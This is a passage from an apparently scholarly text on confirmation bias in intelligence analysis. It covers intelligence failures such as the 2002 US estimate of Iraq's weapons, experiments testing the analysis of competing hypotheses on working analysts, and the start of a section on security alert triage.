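success rate = 49 ÷ (49 + 7 recorded failures + unrecorded failures).

The rate is 88% if there were no unrecorded failures, 64% if there were 21, and 50% if there were 42. Whaley does not estimate how many there were, and an estimate would be hard to obtain.

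The catalogue is even less suitable for estimating how often intelligence services miss an attack. Surprise occurred in 60 of the 67 strategic cases, but a case had to involve surprise or deception to enter the list, so an openly prepared attack that the defender saw coming could not appear. Whaley says that calculating the proportions would require the total number of battles in each war, which he did not have. He also warns that his contrast cases were not a random sample, and he avoids statistical inference throughout.

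A historian would need four numbers to calculate the rates that a black-box study of fingerprint examiners provides. For the same intelligence service over the same period, these are the attacks it foresaw, the attacks it missed, the warnings that were not followed by an attack, and the quiet periods it correctly identified. Historians have good records of missed attacks because these lead to inquiries, but almost none of quiet periods, which are by far the most numerous.

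If a defender heeds a correct warning and mobilises, the attacker may see this and postpone. The warning then looks like a false alarm, and the analyst who gave it may lose credibility. This may have happened in the spring of 1973, but Egypt may instead have postponed at Moscow's request, or never have intended to attack that early. The ground truth is uncertain because it depends on what Egypt would have done if Israel had not mobilised.

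The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 added another failure to the record but did not supply any of the missing numbers. In February 2025 the Israeli army published summaries of its own inquiries, which found that military intelligence had wrongly believed that Hamas did not want a large-scale war, that it had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass assault and thought it unrealistic, and that the army had expected a warning. In March 2025 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published a summary that also admitted mishandling the plan. Both organisations were investigating themselves, and the Shin Bet's further claim that government policy had helped Hamas grow stronger was politically contested. Commentators often call the belief about Hamas a second "conception". The comparison is theirs and was made after the event, but the inquiries do describe a similar reliance on a settled belief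 and a promised warning. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports that a generation of intelligence officers had studied the Agranat report as a cautionary tale, so ignorance of the 1973 failure is an unlikely cause.

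## The United States estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported weapons in Iraq that did not exist. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative document they write together. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, and most of them judged with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. This was a false positive, the opposite of the Israeli analysts' failure to foresee the 1973 attack.

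The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological stocks soon after the Gulf War of 1991 and had not tried to revive its nuclear programme. Intelligence judgments can rarely be checked against findings this close to ground truth.

Three official inquiries examined the error. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) had unanimous support from both parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. The committee found that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). Lord Butler led a review of British intelligence in the same year.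 The *Case Study* (2005) by the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed, gives the most detailed account of the two strands that mattered most. All three inquiries knew the outcome when they began, and the commission called hindsight an occupational hazard.

### Two earlier underestimates

Before they overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002, American analysts had underestimated them. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer to having one than almost anyone expected. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but it had made 30,165. Iraq hid much of this until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected.

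Analysts concluded that Iraq hid weapons well and that their own mistakes had been failures to detect them. When Iraq ended United Nations inspections in 1998, they assumed that it would take advantage of the opportunity. Until the end of 2000, however, they still reported no firm evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Their judgments hardened after they received reports from an Iraqi engineer and samples of aluminium tubes.

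### Curveball and the people who doubted him

The engineer, code-named Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile facilities. The service refused to let American officers question him and passed on its own records instead. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. Largely because of these reports, the agencies moved from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging that it had them.

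Nobody took responsibility for checking Curveball's credibility. Defense Department officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts judged whether a source was credible. But analysts can check only whether a story is consistent, technically possible and compatible with what they already know. Curveball's account passed these checks, as a well-informed liar's account would. A liar who tells analysts what they expect to hear is more likely to pass the last one.

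Several people did doubt him, as the commission's account shows.

| Date | Who raised the doubt | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA | Curveball was hung over and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none | The officer told CIA officials informally |
| Early 2001 | The service handling him | He was "out of control" and it could not find him | CIA analysts learned of this, but analysts at other agencies did not |
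| 2001 | Two foreign services | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he had described for the trailers | Analysts set the images aside or suggested that the wall was a temporary deception |
| April 2002 | Another service receiving his reports | Some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though much of his account seemed true | Analysts still trusted the technical detail |
| Around the start of October 2002 | An official of the handling service, over lunch | He might be a fabricator and had had a breakdown | A CIA division chief says he passed this on, but he thought it "no big deal" |
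| December 2002 | A CIA group chief | His reports had improved over time, then declined once he had the right to stay | An analyst argued the opposite and prevailed |

Most of the early warnings about Curveball reached the CIA's biological weapons analysts, who discounted them. The warnings were mainly about his drinking and reliability, while the analysts were judging his story. They knew how important he was, and they trusted the story. The October warning came as the estimate was going to press, but the division chief did not think it urgent because he assumed that other sources supported the judgment. The CIA's head of operations thought credibility was a question for analysts, and he did not recall knowing in December how much depended on Curveball.

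The estimate attributed the mobile facilities to several sources, which hid its reliance on one main source. The three others had each contributed one report. One of them retracted his claim in 2003. Another, supplied by an Iraqi exile group, was a known fabricator. The Defense Department had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

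A memorandum written after the December argument listed supposed corroboration for Curveball, including a claim that American contractors had replicated his design and that "it works". Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, later investigated this claim and concluded that nobody had built such a unit and that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

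On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the mobile laboratories. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director beforehand and mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, the night before. The deputy director does not remember being warned, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball. The Silberman-Robb Commission could not settle this, but it found that the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it upwards.

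The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records showed that he had been abroad when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. The CIA withdrew all his reports in May. It suspected that he had lied to gain asylum and found no sign that anyone had directed him to give false evidence.

### One set of tubes, two readings

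In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type needed for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed with the Department of Energy.

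| Feature | Reading as centrifuge parts | Evidence for rockets, or against the nuclear reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Suggested a nuclear use | At least fourteen countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared using it in 1996 |
| Wall thickness | Too thick for a rocket | Identical to the tubes in Iraq's 1996 rockets |
| Precise manufacture | Unnecessary for a rocket | Less precise than Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision |
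| Price of up to $17.50 each | High, so the purchase was a priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
| Iraq's statement that they were for rockets | A cover story | True |

Every agency agreed that the tubes could serve as rotors, and the CIA stressed this agreement to senior officials. In Thompson's notation, the agencies asked whether the evidence E was possible under the hypothesis H (centrifuges), but they also needed to ask how probable it was under the alternative A (rockets). The tubes had exactly the same alloy and dimensions as Iraq's existing rocket casings, which is what one would expect under A but would be a coincidence under H.

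Army specialists in conventional weapons said the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. Iraq had copied that rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications. The CIA refused in early September 2002, saying that the tubes were for centrifuges. The agency's certainty led it to reject a simple test, which is the clearest example of confirmation bias in the case.

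The rocket explanation did not fully account for the tubes' strict specifications. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's rocket programme had previously used less precise tubes and was still accepting some shortly before the war. It attributed the strict specifications largely to engineers' fear of their superiors. An analyst could reasonably have kept some doubt, as the British did. The Butler Review, quoted in *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, called the British assessment "careful in its description" of what the tubes were for.

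The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still joined the majority in judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on weaker evidence, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Those reports came from forged documents, one of which put a meeting on a Wednesday when the date was a Friday. The CIA and DIA would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies" therefore covered agencies that agreed on the conclusion but had incompatible arguments for it. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion.

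### When finding nothing should lower belief

Analysts often attributed missing evidence to Iraq's skill at denial and deception. When they could not find a mobile facility at a reported site by satellite, they assumed Iraq had hidden it. A CIA memorandum to a senior official argued that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the mobile units were "well hidden". The Silberman-Robb Commission commented that analysts apparently never considered that there might be nothing to find.

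Bayes' rule shows how much an empty search should matter. Let P be the probability of hidden laboratories before any search, and d the chance that one search would find them if they existed. Assume that searches fail independently and never produce a false find. After n empty searches,

probability of laboratories = P(1 − d)ⁿ ÷ [P(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − P)].

The table starts from a probability of 80%. All the figures are invented.

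| Chance that a search finds real laboratories | After one empty search | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 78% | 70% |
| 50% | 67% | 11% |
| Even odds: either 0% every time or 50% each time | 75% | 67% |

If concealment is perfect, an empty search is no more informative than the silence of Israel's switched-off listening devices. Otherwise it should lower belief, though perhaps only slightly. (Treating one empty search as proof of innocence, as some language models do, is the opposite mistake.)

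The last row of the table is closest to the analysts' position, because they suspected that Iraq's concealment might defeat every search. It starts with a 40% chance of perfectly hidden laboratories, a 40% chance of findable ones and a 20% chance of none. Five empty searches reduce the chance of findable laboratories to 2% and raise the chance of perfectly hidden ones to 65% and of none to 33%. An analyst could therefore correctly become more convinced that any laboratories must be well hidden, but would be wrong to overlook that the probability of any laboratories existing had dropped from 80% to 67%.

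An empty search should raise the estimated probability that the laboratories existed only if finding nothing was more likely with laboratories than without them. That could happen, for example, if a guilty government cleaned its sites so thoroughly that they looked less suspicious than ordinary ones, but an analyst would need evidence of this. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, by contrast, could properly raise suspicion, because a government with something to hide is more likely to obstruct them.

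What a finding means also depends on how much searching produced it. The judgment that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons rested mainly on satellite images of tanker trucks of a type it had once used to move them. Analysts noticed more of these trucks from March 2002, when American satellites began photographing suspect sites and ammunition depots more widely. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. The analysts did not know how much coverage had changed, so they may have wrongly concluded that there were more trucks.

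They then concluded from the trucks that the shipments contained chemical weapons, that the number of shipments meant the army already had such weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have resumed production. An analyst who was 80% sure of each step, given the one before, should have been only 51% sure of the last.

### Untested assumptions, a reasonable inference or political pressure

The inquiries mainly blame untested assumptions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005), the Senate committee said the CIA's analysts were victims of "groupthink". The Silberman-Robb Commission found that in 12 years the agencies had not produced one paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. Several human sources had said before the war that Iraq had none, but intelligence officers tended to treat these reports as disinformation. Analysts had reversed the burden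 of proof, so only a very well-placed and reliable source could have convinced them that the nuclear programme was inactive. This is strong evidence of confirmation bias because the agencies reached wrong conclusions and also declined to test them.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that the inference was nonetheless reasonable given what analysts knew, but that they held it too confidently. Iraq had built such weapons, used them, lied about them and obstructed inspectors. The record supports much of this argument. Only six or seven senior Iraqi officials probably knew that Saddam had halted the programmes, and his own generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that the weapons did not exist. The Silberman-Robb Commission did not fault the original hypothesis, and doubted that considering the alternative would have changed the conclusion.

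Jervis's argument applies better to the general suspicion than to the tubes. It was very hard to discover whether Saddam had secretly disarmed, but an American government document already gave the dimensions of an Iraqi rocket. In the estimates of the late 1990s, analysts held much the same assumptions and still admitted that they lacked firm evidence. The assumptions did far more damage when analysts used them to judge Curveball and the tubes, and then counted both as independent confirmation.

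The main argument for political pressure is about timing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence on the agencies. Some of the chronology counts against this, since the biological assessment began to change in 2000, before the Bush administration took office, and the CIA's reading of the tubes dates from 2001. The chemical assessment did change sharply in 2002, but the additional satellite coverage could also explain that.

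The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that analysts had changed a judgment because of pressure. All the analysts it interviewed denied doing so, though such self-reports are weak evidence. One Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the nuclear judgment. Analysts also knew that American troops might soon face any weapons Iraq had, and they leaned towards the worst case. In effect, they lowered their decision threshold. This may be sensible when protecting soldiers, but they did not explain it in the estimate.

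So pressure probably made analysts less willing to question the estimate but probably did not cause its main errors. How politicians used the estimate is a separate matter. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the Senate committee concluded in 2008 that the intelligence of the time did not support several of the administration's claims. The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion by politicians in Britain, according to the Acronym Institute.

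### Related errors in a single estimate

The agencies were wrong about Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and most were wrong about the purpose of its drones. They were right that it had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. These five judgments can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they were not independent. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Silberman-Robb Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's fabricated reports about biological weapons then pushed them back, and so contributed to errors about both biological and chemical weapons.

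The inquiries also chose this estimate because it was wrong, much as surprise attacks were more likely to enter Whaley's catalogue, so it can't show how often analysts overestimate an enemy. It does show how an existing belief can make a weak source look credible, and how that source can then seem to confirm the belief. An experimenter could test for this by giving investigators several reports that all come from one person, with a colleague's warning about him elsewhere in the file, and recording whether they notice the shared source and whether they follow up the warning before reaching a verdict.

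## Experiments on confirmation bias in intelligence analysts

The inquiries into the October 1973 war and the Iraq estimate can't show how common confirmation bias is among analysts. Researchers can learn more by giving many analysts the same evidence, and a few have done so since the 1980s. These researchers disagree about whether analysts show the bias at all.

The usual argument that intelligence analysts are prone to confirmation bias comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote articles for the agency about psychological research on judgment from incomplete and ambiguous information. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published them in 1999 as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Heuer believed that analysts may accept a hypothesis mainly because some evidence supports it, and may not lower their confidence enough when that evidence turns out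 to be unreliable. He chose the experiments that seemed to him most relevant to intelligence work, and he warned that a bias found in experiments need not affect every judgment by every person. Because he relied on published psychology, his argument did not establish how far the findings hold for working analysts.

### Army analysts and the enemy's route

In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield problem. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the procedure. Working in pairs, the analysts read a scenario, chose which of three routes the enemy would probably take, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the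 other, and nine were neutral. The analysts gave a new estimate after every round, and at the end they rated how strongly each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted their preferred route.

The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They often called contrary reports neutral, and sometimes called them deliberate deception.

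Some of the rise in confidence may have been justified. Suppose an analyst starts with 50% on the first route, 30% on the second and 20% on the third. Equally strong reports for the first two should keep the ratio between them at 50 to 30 while the third becomes less likely, so her confidence in the first could justifiably rise to as much as 62.5%. Any rise beyond that would need a different explanation. The unequal weighting is better evidence of bias, because equal numbers of reports supported the two leading routes. Analysts have reason to suspect deception, since enemies do plant reports, but an analyst who suspects it only in reports that contradict her can dismiss any evidence against her view.

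### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's remedy was a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. It has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and together cover every possibility.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item. Work along each row, rating the item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent).
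4. Remove items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the likeliest.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify future events to watch for.

Here is a matrix for the copied customer database, with an added hypothesis that an outsider logged in with the departing employee's password. The ratings are invented.

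| Evidence | Employee stole the data | Backup copied the data | Outsider stole the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made at two in the morning | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Login under the employee's name | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Sour message in his e-mail | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| His building pass unused that night | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup scheduled for a different night | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | −4 | 0 |

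The analyst would remove the first row in step 4 because it fits every hypothesis equally well. Working along the rows makes her ask what the login would look like if the employee were innocent, which she might never do if she were building a case against him. ACH then ranks the outsider first because hardly anything in the file bears on an outsider. If she counted the positive ratings as well as the negative ones, the four remaining rows would put the employee first with +2, followed by the outsider with +1 and the backup with −4.

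Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, criticise ACH's rule of ignoring supporting evidence. They suspect it comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientists can disprove theories but never prove them. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a single report seldom disproves a claim about what one government is doing. They also object that ACH never defines "consistent" and has no step that makes analysts consider how common each possibility was to begin with.

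The coarse scale causes another problem. In an example by Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. All of them rate A's items −1, for a total of −5. But one analyst gives −2 readily and scores B at −6, the next scores it at −5, and the last, who rarely gives −2, scores it at −3. The first therefore ranks A above B, the second ranks them equal, and the third ranks B above A, although they agree about the evidence. (Mandel and colleagues print the first and third rankings the wrong way round.)

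Intelligence organisations adopted ACH anyway. After the inquiries into the attacks of September 2001 and the estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, a 2004 law required American agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. In a 2009 handbook, the US government said, without citing evidence, that ACH had proved highly effective with large amounts of data. When Cheikes and colleagues began their own experiment on its effectiveness, they knew of only one other, Folker's in 1999, in which ACH helped intelligence analysts to solve one problem but not another.

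### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Cheikes and colleagues, at the American research organisation MITRE, tested both confirmation bias and the remedy for it. They recruited 24 employees of a large research corporation, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts for 1 to 18 years. Participants judged what caused an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The navy had considered three causes: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device.

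Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and after each round divided 100 points among the three causes. The experimenters randomly assigned half of them to learn ACH and fill in its matrix as they read. The other half rated the evidence only at the end.

The experimenters arranged the evidence so that the first two rounds favoured ramming and the planted device, while the whole file favoured friction. The ACH group still finished with 36 points on ramming and 32 on friction, and the other group with 43 and 29. This is weak evidence that participants failed to give up an early belief, because the whole file favoured friction only slightly. On the experimenters' ratings, support minus contradiction came to 9 for friction, 7.75 for the device and 7.25 for ramming, so an unbiased reader might also have ended with a nearly even split. Nobody has conclusively established the cause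 of the explosion, so the experiment can't show who was right.

Cheikes and colleagues found clearer evidence of bias in the ratings. The more confident participants were in a cause, the more favourably they rated the next round's evidence about it (the combined correlation was 0.31). Only 14 of 984 ratings went in the opposite direction to the experimenters' rating. The bias instead affected the strength of the ratings, with participants giving a +2 where a neutral reader might give a +1.

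| Group | Correlation without ACH | Correlation with ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as analysts (12 people) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| No analyst experience (12 people) | 0.77 | 0.19 |

ACH therefore seemed to help only people who had never been analysts. The former analysts were less biased overall, with a correlation of 0.23 against 0.47 for the others. However, the statistical test treats each person's nine confidence-and-rating pairs as separate observations. The 0.77 comes from only five people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced much of the contrast.

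Prior knowledge, rather than bias, could also explain part of the correlation. An engineer who knows that static electricity can ignite powder might reasonably give friction more points and rate the later evidence about sparks more highly. To rule this out, the experimenters would have had to create the early belief themselves, for example by giving half of the participants a first round that favoured friction.

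Lehner and colleagues republished this experiment in 2008, so citations of the 2004 and 2008 versions refer to the same 24 people. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a team's make-up affects bias. Bias grew in groups whose members shared a viewpoint but fell substantially in mixed groups and among people working alone. All participants used ACH, so the study could not compare results with and without it.

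### Deception and the credibility of a report

Whitesmith's 2019 experiment is closer to the cases that led to ACH becoming compulsory. She adapted her scenario mainly from the Silberman-Robb Commission's account of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, and tested the version of ACH that the British Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence staff. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or serial-position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes the conclusion.

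The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Whitesmith calculated that it had a 78% chance of detecting a large difference between groups (0.8 standard deviations), but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5) and a 23% chance of detecting a small one (0.3). She also assumed that everyone began undecided, at 50% for each of two hypotheses. Participants could therefore become attached only to a belief they formed while reading, which makes the experiment a much milder test than one involving a belief that an agency has held for 12 years.

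The possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced participants' judgments of credibility more than any other factor. In the Cabinet Office's version of ACH, participants rated the credibility of each report but received no guidance on how to do so, and the ratings did not count towards a hypothesis's score. A report that a participant suspected of being planted would therefore count as much as one she trusted.

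### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran a larger randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job. Half learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) before the test and had to use it. The other half were on the same training course but learned ACH only after the test, and they could work however they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and the percentage of each tribe that had each of 12 characteristics, such as being employed or speaking a certain language. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had, and had instructions to assume that his answers were truthful.

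Mandel and colleagues knew every figure, so they could calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent. The last column shows the answer an analyst would get if she used the 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the sizes of the tribes.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if tribe sizes are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
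| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

She would put Acanda first, although it is the least likely tribe. ACH has no step that would correct her.

The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the control group's by 21. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval runs from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that ACH did not improve accuracy much on this task.

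The evidence that ACH did harm is weaker, since a gap in accuracy this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Because the man had to belong to exactly one tribe, each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% on average in the ACH group and 154% in the control group, but this difference was not significant either. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted every analyst's probabilities to total 100%, the gap in accuracy almost disappeared.

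ACH did help analysts rate which characteristics were most informative. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the calculated value of each characteristic, compared with 0.17 for the control group. In the control group, analysts who rated the characteristics well were also more accurate, but in the ACH group they were hardly any more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH makes analysts look closely at each item but then combines the items with a crude sum.

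Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than the training did. Adjusting the probabilities to total 100% reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, so the gain from averaging does not show collective wisdom. But averaging the analysts' answers also made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random numbers did not do.

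Dhami and others examined the same analysts' written work in 2019. Eighty per cent of the control group had drawn up an ACH-style matrix without being told to. The trial therefore compared formal ACH with a similar method that most of the control group had devised themselves, which may be one reason the difference was small. Most of the ACH group broke the rule of counting only contrary evidence, but few analysts in either group counted only supporting evidence.

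Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence never comes as exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. This is a fair reply if ACH is meant to produce accurate probabilities, but it is less convincing if ACH is meant to weaken an analyst's attachment to a favourite hypothesis, because the participants had no favourite among the tribes in the task.

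### Dutch analysts and labelled evidence

Two experiments published in 2024 tested more directly whether people rely only on supporting evidence. Both experiments used tasks that Belton and Dhami designed in 2016, each with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. The materials stated whether each item was consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and participants had to say which hypothesis was more likely.

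Experimenters can infer how participants reason by varying how many items of evidence support and contradict each hypothesis. In a hypothetical task, hypothesis A has six items for it and five against, while B has five for it and one against. A participant who counts only supporting items would choose A, while one who counts only contradicting items, or weighs both, would choose B. A second task with different numbers can distinguish the last two strategies.

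In the first experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university did the first of these tasks, and 56.5% relied only on supporting evidence. Most participants who saw ACH's layout, with the hypotheses in columns, did so, as did most who read plain paragraphs, but most who saw the same matrix with the hypotheses in rows did not. This undermines the belief that ACH's matrix protects people from the bias, although the result comes from one task with mostly young participants, and the experimenters did not register their predictions in advance.

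The second experiment tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course, all of whom used ACH's layout. Two thirds (66.1%) weighed evidence on both sides, 19.4% relied only on supporting evidence and 14.5% only on contradicting evidence. On the task that both groups did, the Dutch participants were about a third as likely as the British ones to rely only on supporting evidence. They also scored higher on a short test of whether people resist obvious but wrong answers (2.3 out of 3, compared with 0.5), so the difference may not come from their work as analysts.

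Another pair of tasks changed the credibility of the evidence so that participants who took it into account would switch from A to B. About 83% of the Dutch participants who had started with A switched. The rate was 98% among those who weighed both supporting and contradicting evidence, and 73% among those who counted only supporting evidence. Of the nine who counted only contradicting evidence, which is the strategy ACH prescribes, only three switched.

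These results show that most of the Dutch participants combine evidence sensibly once someone has labelled it for them. The results cannot show whether participants would label it fairly themselves, and Tolcott and Cheikes found the bias in the labelling. The classification is also slightly too lenient, because it would count someone who picked the second hypothesis in both tasks without thinking as weighing both sides.

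### Two positions on whether analysts are biased

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) treats intelligence analysis as judgment under uncertainty, a process whose failings psychologists have documented well. On this view, analysts should be presumed to share ordinary human biases until evidence shows otherwise. In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of her book, Whitesmith reports a meta-analysis that found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias affects intelligence analysis differently from other analysis. However, she compared intelligence scenarios with other scenarios, so her results don't test whether analysts differ from other people.

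Hubal, Staszewski and Marrin (2007), in *Overcoming decision making bias*, warn that people may over-generalise the psychological findings to analysts. The 2024 experimenters go further and say that their results, together with earlier ones on British analysts, give a different picture of analysts from the one that led to ACH. They cite a survey of 113 analysts by Dhami and Careless, who asked how often the analysts used careful or quick methods at six stages of their work. The analysts reported using careful methods more often than quick ones at three stages, including processing data and communicating conclusions. They reported no such preference when obtaining data and interpreting results, the stages where confirmation bias would do most damage. The survey also relied on self-reports, which are weak evidence on this point.

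Much of this disagreement comes from what each researcher counted as bias.

| What would count as bias | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Giving more weight to reports that support one's choice | Army analysts (Tolcott and colleagues) | Found |
| Rating new evidence in line with current belief | 12 people with analyst experience (Cheikes and colleagues) | Found, but weaker than in 12 people without it |
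| Reading evidence as the opposite of what it shows | All 24 participants (Cheikes and colleagues) | Rare |
| Counting only supporting evidence, already labelled | 62 Dutch analysts and cadets | 19% did so |
| Keeping a choice after the credibility of its evidence changes | The same Dutch participants | 17% did so |
| Asking mainly for evidence of guilt | 191 law students (Maegherman and others, 2020) | Not found |

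The results in the first two rows are compatible with those in the next three, because an analyst can know that a report contradicts her belief, count it, and still give it too little weight. Whitesmith would dispute that even the first two rows show confirmation bias, since she thinks Cheikes and colleagues observed a primacy effect, in which early information counts for more than late information. The two biases do similar practical harm, though their remedies differ. Rereading the file in a different order might reduce a primacy effect, but it would do little for an analyst who had held her belief for years.

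The last row describes the only clear test of one-sided searching, and its participants were students. In the other experiments the researchers chose the evidence, so they could observe how people judged it but not what people would have looked for. The CIA's refusal in 2002 to obtain the specifications of an Italian rocket was a failure to search, which none of the experiments on analysts would have detected.

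Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' real strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the error. Favouring supportive evidence should instead make analysts overconfident, as it seemed to do in the battlefield experiment. But forecasts may become more cautious as managers review them, so the analysts who first wrote them could still have been overconfident.

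Three of the experiments report how many participants had analyst experience, with 12 at MITRE, 50 in the British trial and 62 in the Dutch experiment, or 124 in total. Not all of them were working analysts, because the Dutch group included officer cadets and the MITRE group were employees of a research corporation. The total also omits the army analysts of 1989, Folker's analysts and the participants in several other experiments, many of them extremely small. By comparison, the FBI's 2011 fingerprint test alone had 169 examiners.

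## Security analysts deciding which alerts are real attacks

A security analyst may judge dozens of alerts in a shift, whereas an intelligence analyst may spend weeks on one question. Security analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and handles its security alerts. Software checks network traffic and computer logs against rules that describe suspicious behaviour, and raises an alert when something matches. The analyst first decides whether to close the alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation, a step called alert triage. The most junior staff usually do this.

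If an analyst closes an alert about a real attack, the alert may never get another look. Passing it on does not guarantee a response either. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that in 2013 new software at the American retailer Target detected the malware that thieves used to steal customers' card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alert to a team in Minneapolis, which ignored it.

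### Why most alerts are harmless

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic, so even accurate software raises mostly false alarms. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) logged about 100 million connection attempts in two and a half weeks on a network of some 1,500 computers. If 1,000 of those attempts had been part of attacks, and software had flagged all 1,000 along with one in every thousand of the others, it would have raised about 101,000 alerts, of which only about 1% would have been real.

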